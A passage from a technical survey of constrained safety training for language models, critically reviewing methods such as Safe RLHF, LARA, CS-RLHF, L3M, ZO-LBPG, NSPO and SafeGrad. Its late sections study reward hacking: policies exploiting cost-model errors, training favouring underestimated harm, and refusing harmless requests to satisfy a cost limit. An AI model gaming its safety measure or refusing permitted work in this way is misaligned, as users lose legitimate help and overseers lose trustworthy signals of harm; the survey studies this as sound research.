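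The one-shot method's guarantee instead assumes that the true optimal policy also satisfies the limit under the learned cost model. Du and colleagues consider this assumption hard to verify. Both methods still depend on the learned cost model.

### LARA: choosing among responses without retraining

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proposes a method, LARA, that leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. LARA generates several responses to each of a small set of calibration prompts, scores them with a reward model (R) and a cost model (C), and searches for the multiplier λ. When a user later sends a prompt, the system uses best-of-N sampling, which means it generates N responses and returns the one with the highest R − λC.

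Because the policy stays fixed, it cannot oscillate with the multiplier. The developer can also change the cost limit by repeating the search instead of retraining the model. However, the system must generate and score N responses for every answer.

The formula describes a policy that reweights the reference model's responses. Best-of-N sampling does not do exactly this, although the paper states that the calibrated multiplier corresponds to the constrained optimum for best-of-N. If N = 1, for instance, the system always returns an ordinary response from the reference model, whatever the multiplier. The average cost is therefore at the limit only if N and the KL weight happen to match well enough. For methods that adjust each word as the model writes it, the paper describes the multiplier as a heuristic.

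Estimating the multiplier from samples adds another error. The calculation weights each response by exp((R − λC)/β). With β = 0.1, a response whose net score R − λC is 1 higher gets about 22,000 times the weight, so one response can dominate the estimate for a prompt. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1 and the search covers multipliers up to 2, the paper's error bound contains the factor e^(12/β), which is about 10^52 at β = 0.1. This makes the bound useless for any feasible number of samples, although the actual error can be much smaller.

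The empirical results were better than the bound suggests. In tests with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, multipliers below the calibrated value violated the limit, while higher ones satisfied it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. For the Llama model, the calibrated multiplier was 0.6. Best-of-N with this value had the best trade-off among the methods that did not retrain the model, but Safe RLHF had the best overall.

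The results depended heavily on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini judged the Llama model's responses, best-of-N's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings barely changed with the multiplier, even when it was zero. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini rating overall quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. That is plausible, but it is also possible that a lower cost score did not always mean a noticeably safer response. LARA would not detect this because it chooses its multiplier using a cost model.

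### CS-RLHF: a fixed penalty above the limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also avoids a learned multiplier. Its method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

J_R − w·max(0, J_C − d)

with a fixed weight w, plus the usual KL penalty. This is the exact penalty from the theory sections, which cannot lag but can cause jitter at the limit.

The paper cites earlier work for the claim that learned multipliers make training unstable. It also compares a penalty multiplier that varied between 3 and 10 with one fixed at 30. With the varying multiplier, many responses to adversarial prompts still had costs above the limit. With the fixed multiplier, all responses had low costs, but many also had low rewards. The paper attributes the weaker safety partly to the varying multiplier's instability. However, the fixed multiplier was at least three times as large, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of instability from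 that of a weaker penalty.

CS-RLHF also uses a new cost model, trained on 2,500 responses labelled as safe or unsafe. Human judges compared CS-RLHF's answers with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. Counting each tie as half a win, CS-RLHF won 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. Its win rates for harmlessness were only 52% against SACPO and 51% against P-SACPO, two methods based on DPO.

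The paper tests CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get around a model's safeguards. CS-RLHF's own cost model rated 106 of the CS-RLHF responses and 22 of the Safe RLHF responses as safe. That cost model had also guided CS-RLHF's training, so these counts probably overstate the difference. Since CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, the experiments do not show how much the penalty contributed. The paper lists separating their effects as future work.

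### What CS-RLHF certifies

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem. Under this theorem, an optimal policy exceeds the cost limit by at most ε if the reward always lies between −R_max and R_max and w is at least R_max/ε. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε receives a penalty larger than any possible reward, so its score is negative. The proof assumes that the best feasible policy scores at least zero, so the violating policy cannot be optimal.

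That last step does not follow from the stated assumptions, because expected reward can be negative. The proof works if w is at least 2R_max/ε, because a violating policy then scores below −R_max, the lowest possible reward. The theorem also omits the KL penalty that CS-RLHF uses in training.

The guarantee can be very loose at practical weights. CS-RLHF scores costs from 0 to 1 and treats scores below 0.5 as safe. With a weight of 30, rewards between -10 and 10, and a cost limit of 0.5, the original theorem allows an average cost of about 0.83. The corrected version allows 1.17, which rules out nothing because costs cannot exceed 1. The general theory of exact penalties guarantees no violation at the optimum, but it requires a weight above the correct multiplier, which developers do not normally know.

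The theorem covers only the average cost, so individual responses can still be harmful. It also describes an optimal policy, which PPO is not guaranteed to find.

The cost model's errors are another limitation. On 1,000 test prompts, it rated 898 of CS-RLHF's responses as safe, but human experts judged 56 of those unsafe. The certificate therefore does not guarantee safety as people judge it.

For best-of-N sampling, the paper proves a version that applies to each selected response instead of the average. If at least one of the N candidates has a cost within the limit and the weight is high enough, the selected response exceeds the limit by at most ε. As before, the proof has a gap when rewards are negative, and doubling the weight repairs it. The corrected result is stronger than a limit on the average and does not depend on PPO finding an optimum, but it still concerns only the cost model's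 score.

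## Language-model experiments with barriers and projections

A log barrier needs a strictly feasible starting policy, and choosing safe step sizes requires bounds that nobody can calculate for a large network. Researchers who apply barriers to language models have therefore either relaxed the barrier or trained very few parameters. Most projection methods for language models have no cost limit and are instead designed to stop training for one goal from undoing progress on another.

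### A barrier that continues beyond the limit

*L3Ms Lagrange Large Language Models* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a barrier during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Its method, L3M, minimizes the imitation loss without a KL penalty, while requiring the model's own responses to reach minimum average scores on qualities such as harmlessness.

The barrier follows the logarithm only down to a margin of η², where η is the barrier weight. From there it continues as a straight line with the same slope. For a single constraint, the implied multiplier is

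λ = η/max(margin, η²),

which never exceeds 1/η. Beyond the limit, the relaxed barrier is therefore a linear penalty of weight 1/η, much like an exact penalty. Training can start from an infeasible model, but later policies can also cross the limit.

During training, η shrinks exponentially from 1 to 10⁻⁶, so the largest possible multiplier grows from 1 to a million. To keep steps stable, L3M randomly chooses either the task or the constraints for each step, with equal probability, and clips the two kinds of gradient separately to a length of at most 1.

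The driving example, with its limit of 1, shows why clipping matters. Suppose η = 0.01 and a plain gradient step of size 0.1 has taken the policy to x = 1.02. The multiplier is now 100, so an unclipped constraint step would move x to about −9. With clipping, x moves to 0.92. A task step would move x up by about 0.09, so late in training L3M resembles the switching rules described earlier, with a coin flip choosing the step, and it can jitter as they do.

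L3M estimates the margin with a moving average, which causes a delay like the one in Safe RLHF. Dhillon and colleagues note that convergence is not guaranteed in this setting.

### Tests on LLaMA-7B

The first experiments limited the average length of responses, which can be measured exactly, like the costs in a robot simulator. Ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, gave responses averaging 121.6 tokens. Dhillon and colleagues trained ten L3M models with different permitted ranges, and each model's average fell within its range. The model with a range of 87.5 to 100 tokens, for example, averaged 92.7.

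The task loss hardly changed, which suggests that these limits were easy to satisfy. The loss depends on how well the model predicts fixed example answers, so it does little to favour any particular length. Seven of the ten average lengths were within two tokens of the middle of the range, where a barrier on each side would push them. If the loss had favoured longer responses, training should have ended near the upper limit whenever that limit was below 121.6 tokens.

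The second set of experiments required minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from two learned reward models. The comparison method used a learned multiplier, as Safe RLHF does, but with the same imitation loss as L3M. The table shows the task loss for the three pairs of thresholds that both methods attempted. Dhillon and colleagues call this loss "perplexity", which usually means the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, but their figure is the average itself.

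| Minimum helpfulness | Minimum harmlessness | Loss with learned multiplier | Loss with L3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.825 | 0.820 |

The learned multiplier overshot the required scores and had a slightly higher loss than L3M. L3M's loss ranged from 0.804 to 0.820 across all seven pairs of thresholds tested. Four of those pairs have no counterpart for the learned multiplier, so the fair comparison is the gap of 0.004 to 0.008 in the table.

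That gap is about the same size as the uncertainty in an average over about 1,700 examples, which is roughly 0.007. The reported standard deviation of 0.3 is much larger, but it mostly reflects differences between test examples. Comparing the two methods example by example could show whether the difference is real, but Dhillon and colleagues don't report such a comparison or repeated training runs.

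The learned multiplier was also extremely sensitive to its learning rate, so better tuning might have closed the gap. The stronger result is that L3M met a range of thresholds without searching for penalty weights. The evaluation covers the final models and does not include a count of violations during training.

### ZO-LBPG on a small synthetic problem

ZO-LBPG, the barrier method with safe step sizes, is designed to keep the policy feasible throughout training. Chen and colleagues compared it with a primal-dual method that also estimates gradients by slightly changing the policy and collecting judgments.

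Their synthetic problem has six states, three actions and three constraints, and the policy has 18 parameters. All three constraints are active at the optimum, which has a reward of 5.31. Both methods started from a strictly feasible policy with a reward of 3.87 and ran for 2,000 iterations with ten random seeds. In the low-noise runs, 64 simulated judges answered each question. The high-noise runs used eight judges per question and fewer responses.

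| Method | Noise | Policies that broke a constraint | Smallest margin | Final shortfall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | Low | 0% | +0.081 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | High | 0% | +0.127 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | Low | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | High | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0.18 |

ZO-LBPG's slightly changed policies also stayed feasible, but staying safe greatly reduced the reward. With low noise, ZO-LBPG achieved about 60% of the available improvement over the starting policy, while the primal-dual method achieved 94%. With high noise, ZO-LBPG achieved only 35% because it needs a larger safety margin.

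When Chen and colleagues also gave the primal-dual method the paired random numbers that make ZO-LBPG's gradient estimates less noisy, its share of infeasible policies fell only from 66.6% to 64.1%. They conclude that the multiplier's oscillation, rather than gradient noise, causes the violations.

The high share of infeasible policies partly reflects the number of constraints. If a policy hovered around three limits and broke each one independently half the time, it would break at least one 87.5% of the time, even if every violation was tiny. The primal-dual method also targeted the limits themselves. Chen and colleagues tried four combinations of step sizes, which left between 33% and 83% of policies infeasible, and chose the one whose average margin was closest to zero. They did not test a slightly stricter limit, which might have prevented most violations while reducing reward less than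 the barrier did.

### ZO-LBPG with eight parameters of a language model

The language-model test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues froze the model's roughly three billion parameters and added eight trainable ones, two at each of four places in the network. The added parameters shift the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. At each place, one parameter shifts the activations along a direction that separates safe from unsafe responses, and the other shifts them along a direction that separates more helpful from less helpful ones.

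The researchers computed these directions from existing response pairs before training. When they derived directions from the model's weights alone, adjusting the controls hardly changed helpfulness or harmlessness. The method therefore had to choose good settings for a few useful controls, which is much easier than training the whole model.

The test used 256 simulated judges instead of people. The judges answered each question with probabilities based on hidden scores, which the researchers took from the Safe RLHF reward and cost models and rescaled to between 0 and 5. Each run had 300 iterations and three seeds, except the helpfulness-only run, which had one seed. In the first two rows below, all figures except the smallest margins are averages over the seeds.

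| Training method | Policies with a negative estimated margin | Smallest estimated margin | Helpfulness over the last 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| Helpfulness only | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

Helpfulness started at 2.39 and rose by 0.35 with ZO-LBPG and by 0.55 with the primal-dual method. For the primal-dual method's feasible policies alone, helpfulness was 2.86, still above ZO-LBPG's.

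The primal-dual violations were too large and too frequent to be measurement noise alone. In 31.3% of the primal-dual policies, the estimated margin was more than two standard errors below zero. Chen and colleagues describe the policy moving back and forth across the limit as the multiplier built up and decayed. This is more direct evidence of oscillation in a language model than the experiments in the previous section provide. But some violation was unavoidable, because the multiplier started at zero and rose only after a violation.

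The barrier's smallest measured margin, +0.025, is half its standard error of about 0.05, so that estimate alone does not rule out a small violation. But it is the lowest of several hundred estimates, and the barrier runs settled at a margin of about 0.17. Even if the true margin had stayed at exactly that level, we would expect chance alone to produce a lowest estimate of about 0.02. The result is therefore compatible with a policy that never came close to the limit.

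The evidence for the slightly changed policies is weaker. Each produced only one response, so Chen and colleagues could check the policies' average margin at each iteration but not the margin of any one policy. The step rule also relied on measured quantities instead of proven bounds. For example, they used five times the largest measured value for the curvature of the cost. The formal guarantee therefore does not strictly apply to this run.

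Each iteration used 1,024 responses to measure the margin and 512 pairs to estimate the gradients, with 256 judgments per question. Training eight parameters therefore took about 524,000 simulated judgments per iteration and 157 million per run, which would be impractical to collect from people.

### Null-space projection for general abilities

Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics, coding or following instructions, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to prevent it by changing the model only in ways that do not affect how it processes general prompts.

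Suppose a layer of the network multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. General prompts always produce inputs proportional to (1, 0), and a harmful prompt produces (0.6, 0.8). To raise the output on the harmful prompt, safety training follows the gradient (0.6, 0.8). A unit step would raise that output by 1 but would also change the output for the general input (1, 0) by 0.6. Projection removes the gradient's first component, leaving (0, 0.8), so the general output stays the same and the harmful prompt's output still rises by 0.64.

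The method, NSPO, does this for the layers of a real model. It records the inputs to each layer on 1,000 prompts about common sense, mathematics and code. It then finds the directions in which these inputs have almost no component, called the null space, and restricts the safety updates to them. The updates come from GRPO without its KL penalty, and the classifier Llama Guard scores the responses for safety.

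| Measure | Llama3-8B before | Llama3-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, HarmBench | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Harmful responses, SORRY-Bench | 34.2% | 16.8% | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| Correct answers, GSM8K mathematics | 75.4% | 76.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval instructions | 96.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

General abilities barely changed on most tests. The largest drop shown here was three percentage points on AlpacaEval for the Llama model. Ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty made the model safe but reduced its general abilities, while adding the penalty preserved those abilities but made the model less safe. NSPO largely avoided both problems. This comparison is more informative than the one with Safe RLHF, which raised the share of harmful responses on HarmBench from 7.5% to 41.3% for the Llama model and so was probably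 badly suited to the setup.

NSPO still trades safety against ability, and the size of the null space sets the balance. Niu and colleagues found that a stricter definition of "hardly use" preserved abilities better but gave less safety. Recording a larger number of general prompts had the same effect, since it left fewer directions free. The tests do not specifically measure whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests, which a safety classifier would be unlikely to penalize.

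### Orthogonal gradients for general abilities

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients instead of layer inputs to protect general abilities. Its method, OGPSA, takes a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, calculates which small parameter changes would affect the model's loss on each set, and removes those directions from the safety update. In the main experiments, it removes only two directions and recalculates them every few steps because they change as the model does.

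OGPSA works with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both in sequence. In the two-stage version, the main score, average gain, rose from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama3.1-8B. Average gain is the mean relative change from the original model over ten tests, so a test with a very low starting value can dominate it.

On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the Qwen model originally answered 3.33% correctly. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 0.53%, while OGPSA kept it at 3.03%. This 2.5-point difference accounts for about 86% of the improvement in the headline score. For the Llama model, removing SimpleQA from the average reverses the result, and ordinary training shows a larger gain (31.4%) than OGPSA (28.6%).

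The separate tests show that OGPSA can preserve useful abilities, but sometimes with a considerable loss of safety. On IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions, ordinary safety training lowered the Qwen model's score from 64.3% to 51.9%, while OGPSA kept it at 64.0%. Qwen's score on WildChat, a safety test, was 63.6% with OGPSA, slightly lower than the 65.8% with ordinary training. The Llama model also followed instructions better with OGPSA, but its WildChat score fell from 59.4% to 45.8%.

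Sun and colleagues' method guarantees preservation only to first order and only for the chosen reference examples. Small errors from curvature can add up over many steps, as they can when moving along a cost limit. Keeping the original two directions throughout DPO training removed most of the benefit on SimpleQA, where the score was 1.50% instead of 3.35%.

*SAVeR²* (2026) applies a similar projection while training a model on safety, reasoning and harmless requests together. It uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. To first order, the projection stops safety updates from harming reasoning. But when the two goals conflict severely, it removes much of the safety update, so the model can remain less safe. A developer who wants safety to take priority needs to project the reasoning updates instead, so that they don't harm safety.

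### Keeping a model safe while it learns a task

Companies often let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) protects the model by changing the task gradient. When a step that improves the task would worsen a separate safety loss, the method removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the safety gradient, as BSPG does with the reward and cost gradients. It then adds the safety gradient. The safety loss is a KL divergence that keeps the model's responses to 100 harmful prompts close to the original model's.

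Yi and colleagues fine-tuned models with four to eight billion parameters by training only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. In the main experiment, Gemma-3-4B learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews from 1,000 examples. When a quarter of the examples were harmful, the model gave unsafe responses to 53.8% of harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.2% after SafeGrad. Task accuracy was almost the same, at 94.0% and 93.9%.

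The gradients conflicted only slightly. When a quarter of the data was harmful, their cosine similarity was −0.05, on a scale where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The projection therefore removes a component only 5% as long as the task gradient, but over about 1,000 steps, a small push in a consistent direction can add up to a large loss of safety.

The projection was probably not the only reason for the result. When a fifth of the data was harmful, mixing safety examples into the training data left 32.7% of responses unsafe. SafeGrad reduced this to 11.7% with an ordinary loss on safety examples and to 4.4% with the KL loss. The ablations do not include the KL loss without projection. Yi and colleagues also used the AdamW optimizer, which separately rescales each parameter's gradient and can bring back some of the conflict that the projection removed.

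Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, use a null space for the same purpose. Their method, GuardSpace, records layer inputs on harmful prompts and restricts task updates to directions orthogonal to those inputs. It also freezes the parts of the weights that most affect responses to such prompts. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, GuardSpace reduced the average share of harmful responses to 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier method, and raised accuracy from 26% to 28%. The protection covers inputs similar to the recorded ones, so a new jailbreak that produces different inputs could still elicit a response altered by the fine-tuning.

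Task training does not always need such protection. Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict between the gradients when the task data contained no harmful examples. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without making a model less safe. However, other researchers have found that supervised fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the data is harmless, so developers have to measure the effect for each task.

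### Whether safety can be separated from ability

Projection works best if safety and general ability depend on different directions in the model. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found no such separation in five Llama and Qwen models with up to seven billion parameters (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*). They identified the directions in which earlier safety training had changed the weights most, then fine-tuned the models on a mix of 80% mathematics data and 20% harmful examples.

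Removing the identified directions from the resulting update made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Mathematical accuracy fell faster than when the researchers removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. The directions appeared to matter for learning in general. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping activations, which is a potential problem for null-space methods such as NSPO and GuardSpace.

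These findings do not contradict the SafeGrad results, because Ponkshe and colleagues removed a fixed set of directions after training, whereas SafeGrad recalculates a single direction at every step and only has to avoid an immediate conflict. NSPO's results are also consistent with a partial overlap, since a stricter null space preserved more ability but gave less safety. Still, these findings make it unlikely that a developer could find a set of safety directions once and protect them permanently without any tradeoff.

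### What researchers have tested at full model size

In models with seven or eight billion parameters, L3M has met limits on average scores at the end of training, and projection methods have reduced damage to abilities or existing safety. None of these experiments shows that every policy stayed within a cost limit while all parameters were being trained. ZO-LBPG comes closest to showing this, but it trained only eight parameters.

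Projection methods such as NSPO, OGPSA and SafeGrad do not enforce a cost limit, so their results provide little evidence about how CPO or BSPG would perform on language models. A direct test would be to train a whole model with a barrier and safe step sizes, evaluate each intermediate policy on fresh responses, and compare the result with training that uses a learned multiplier and a slightly stricter limit.

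Such a test would require many responses just to measure each policy accurately. In the Qwen experiment, 1,024 responses per iteration gave a standard error of about 0.05. Confirming a margin of 0.01 at two standard errors would require a standard error of 0.005, which would take about 100,000 responses per policy.

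## Evidence that models exploit the safety measure

Even 100,000 responses per policy would only establish its average score under the cost model. A policy can meet a limit on that score and still be unsafe if the cost model misjudges its responses, or if low scores on harmless prompts offset high scores on dangerous ones. It can also lower its score by refusing harmless requests, which doesn't prevent any harm.

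### Errors in the cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (CS-RLHF) criticizes Safe RLHF's cost model for reacting to keywords instead of meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response says this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model gives this response 0.80, where scores above 0.5 count as unsafe, while CS-RLHF's gives it 0.05. A refusal that calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical" gets 0.70 from Safe RLHF's model and 0.35 from CS-RLHF's.

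The paper also compares the two cost models on Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 responses as safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of them. The experts judged at least 714 of the 1,000 responses safe, which means Safe RLHF's cost model rejected at least 628 safe responses.

Keywords may not fully explain this result. Safe RLHF trained its policy towards an average cost of −3, well below the line between safe and unsafe, so its cost model should classify most of the policy's responses as safe. Harder prompts, a different version of the cost model or the conversion to a 0-to-1 scale could also have lowered the count.

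Harmful responses that pass matter more for safety than safe responses that are rejected. The new cost model rejects far fewer safe responses, but the responses it accepts are about as likely to be harmful. Of the responses that each cost model rated safe, experts judged about 9% unsafe (8 of 94 and 72 of 786). *Certifiable Safe RLHF* warns that harmful responses can pass by avoiding the flagged words, but these counts don't show how often training produces responses that do this.

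The paper also argues that training on comparisons can push a safe response over the line. In Safe RLHF's training data, labels favour a score below zero for a safe response, while comparisons favour a higher score for the more harmful of two responses. Suppose two responses are both safe, but the second is slightly more harmful. If the first has a fixed score of −0.9, the second's best score C satisfies

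σ(C) = (N/K)·(1 − σ(C + 0.9)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), N is the number of comparisons and K the number of labels. Since K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, the paper sets N/K to (K − 1)/2. With five responses, this ratio is 2 and C is about 0.1, so a response labelled safe has an unsafe score.

The example probably overstates the problem. Every comparison in the Safe RLHF loss comes with labels for both responses, so adding comparisons also adds labels. The ratio for the second response is then 1, and C is −0.45, which is safe. In real training, the first response's score can also fall, which leaves room for the second response's score to be below zero. A cost model that cannot distinguish the two responses well may still make this error, but the example doesn't show that larger datasets make it worse.

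Learned scores also become less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the text the scoring model was trained on. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared small reward models with a large "gold" model that stood in for human judgment. The two agreed on 75.9% of comparisons when responses contained only tokens that were plausible under the small model's training data. For other responses, agreement fell to 58.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. These responses became more common during training. A cost model trained on comparisons could fail in the same way.

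### How selection favours underestimates

Selecting policies by noisy cost estimates favours those whose costs are underestimated, and the effect can be large. Suppose a policy's true cost is 0.2 above the limit, and the measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The policy passes a single test about 25% of the time. If the developer tests ten such policies with independent errors, at least one passes more than 94% of the time. On average, the lowest of the ten measurements is 0.46 below the true cost, so the selected policy will often appear to be comfortably within the limit.

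Fresh responses correct for sampling luck but not for errors in the cost model, and training can favour the responses that the model underrates. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy weights each response by exp((R − λC)/β), as the first section explained. Suppose the measured cost C is the true cost plus an error e. Under the reference model, let e be normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, and unrelated to the reward or the true cost. The weighting then multiplies the probability of each error by exp(−λe/β), which shifts the average error from zero to

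−λs²/β.

With λ = 1, β = 0.1 and s = 0.3, the shift is −0.9. A policy whose measured cost is at the limit would therefore have a true cost 0.9 above it. Since the best policy usually lies at the limit, it has no margin to absorb this error. If the constraint is inactive, λ is zero and the shift disappears.

The figure is only an illustration, because real errors are bounded and often related to the reward, and training may not reach the policy in the formula. Still, it suggests that a larger multiplier makes the policy favour underestimates more strongly, while a stronger KL penalty weakens the effect.

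### Harmless prompts can offset dangerous ones

As the first section showed, a limit on the average harm score can allow harmful responses even if every score is correct. For example, if 90% of prompts have a harm score of −1 and 10% have a score of +8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero.

Rectified policy optimization addresses this by penalizing violations on each prompt separately. With a limit of zero, the rectified cost max(0, C) is 0 for the harmless prompts and 8 for the dangerous ones, so the average is 0.8. That average reaches zero only if no prompt exceeds the limit.

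By contrast, CS-RLHF's training penalty applies to the average cost, so here it would be max(0, −0.1) = 0. The best-of-N version in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* penalizes each response separately, which is more cautious because, by Jensen's inequality, the average of the rectified costs is never lower than the rectified average cost.

Rectifying each prompt's cost causes measurement noise to inflate the average violation. If a prompt's true cost is exactly at the limit and its measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average measured violation is 0.12, because only overestimates count. The penalty therefore pushes the policy further inside the limit than necessary. Unless the method also rectifies each response separately, safe responses to a prompt can still offset rare harmful ones.

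### Refusal as cheap compliance

A limit on average cost can also reward a policy for refusing the wrong prompts. Suppose 80% of prompts are harmless and answering them has a cost of −1, while 20% are dangerous and answering them has a cost of +8. The average cost is 0.8, above a limit of zero. If refusing has a cost of −3, the policy can meet the limit by refusing half of the harmless prompts while still answering every dangerous one.

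Refusing dangerous prompts would normally be a better solution, because each refusal lowers the cost by 11, compared with 2 for refusing a harmless prompt. Training would favor refusing harmless prompts only if answering a dangerous prompt earned more than 5.5 times as much reward as answering a harmless one, or if the policy could not tell the two apart.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the reward affects refusals. They trained vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Apart from small adjustments for length and repetition, their simplest reward was as follows:

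| Type of question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

If a model cannot tell whether a question is risky or harmless, refusing gives a higher expected reward than answering whenever the probability of risk is above one third. In the main training set, 234 of 649 questions (36%) were risky, so refusing everything gave slightly more reward than answering everything.

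A much larger model judged the responses and counted one as reward hacking if, for example, it ignored the question or needlessly refused to answer. The table shows the share of such responses when the data contained no ambiguous questions.

| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or answer only | 42.6% | 18.3% |
| Also compares the response with a reference answer | 25.5% | 11.9% |
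| Also checks for keywords describing the image | 27.7% | 14.1% |

Under the simplest reward, adding ambiguous questions raised the smallest model's rate to 48.1%. Even for the largest model, this reward made 54.9% of responses worse than before reinforcement learning.

To check whether training had created these failures, Yao and colleagues looked only at responses that earned a higher reward than the original model's. In several settings, hacking was more common among these responses than among all responses. This is evidence that training reinforced new failures rather than just leaving old ones in place.

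The reward that used a reference answer also changed the scores for refusing, so comparing responses with that answer doesn't fully explain the lower hacking rates. The keyword check raised the rates again because a response could earn credit by naming objects without using the image properly. When a large vision-language model checked the use of the image instead, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. But that test used questions about charts, so the better checker may not account for the whole difference.

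These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model refuse harmless requests when the reward favours refusal. However, Yao and colleagues designed the simplest reward to cause such refusals, and they did not use a cost limit. Their refusal rates therefore don't predict how often a model trained under a limit would refuse.

Models can also exploit learned reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model's responses first improve during training, but the model later learns to exploit the reward model, which can make its responses repetitive or overcautious. The paper's reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a representation meant to keep only information relevant to human preferences. In this representation, responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking lay far from the original model's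 responses.

Miao and colleagues therefore penalize distance from the original responses during training. GPT-4 compared the resulting Llama-2-7B model with one trained using a standard reward model and a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts, it preferred the former in 42.8% of comparisons and the latter in 16.1%, and judged the rest ties. These comparisons measure overall quality, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary refusals.

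### Constrained RLHF: stopping before a score becomes misleading

Constraints can also stop training from raising a score too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used them to keep each reward score near its "proxy point", the value beyond which higher scores go with lower true quality.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations and used two scores. METEOR measures how closely a reply matches the wording of a reference reply. The intent score measures whether a classifier assigns both replies the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. As a stand-in for true quality, they used the average of six other text measures. They chose these six because optimizing either score too far would lower them, not because the six modelled human preferences.

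To find the proxy points, the researchers trained models on one score at a time without a KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation measure rose and then fell. Because the two scores are correlated, the best value of each depends on the other. They therefore fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation measure from both scores and took its highest point, at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48.

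They then compared several ways to use these thresholds:

| Method | Objective | Constraint on each score |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the initial model | At or above its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the initial model | Equal to its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Maximize both scores, with a limit on KL divergence | At or below its proxy point |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO scored better in evaluation than PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues gave PPO ten tuning runs, as many as they had used to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead of μ-PPO, whose intent score continued to rise beyond its proxy point. All-PPO did less well, which they attribute to unstable training. ξ-PPO also remained more stable than PPO in training runs three times as long.

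Changing the thresholds by 10% in either direction made the results worse. Lower thresholds sped up early progress but led to a lower final level, while higher ones pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. The thresholds from the fitted surface also worked better than those found for each score separately.

Another variant used the Nelder–Mead method to search for the thresholds during a single training run. This method tries several combinations of thresholds and repeatedly replaces the worst one. It saved a lot of computation, but some runs settled on a combination that was only locally best. The range of achievable thresholds was also small, so the search may have started near a good combination.

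All of these methods need some access to the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues used the same evaluation measure to choose the thresholds and to judge the final models. The experiment therefore shows that constraints can help when a developer can occasionally check true quality, but not that a developer can find a score's proxy point from the score alone.

Training against a safety cost can push the score so low that it no longer tracks harm. An ordinary cost limit gives some protection, because a learned multiplier falls once the cost is below the limit. But developers set the limit by how much harm they will accept, and the cost model may become unreliable before the policy reaches that limit.

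### What the 2025 reimplementation found

Dai, Chen and colleagues tested ξ-PPO on Alpaca-7B with learned reward models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled their training data and then scored the results. After several trial runs, the researchers chose the most cautious proxy point they had found.

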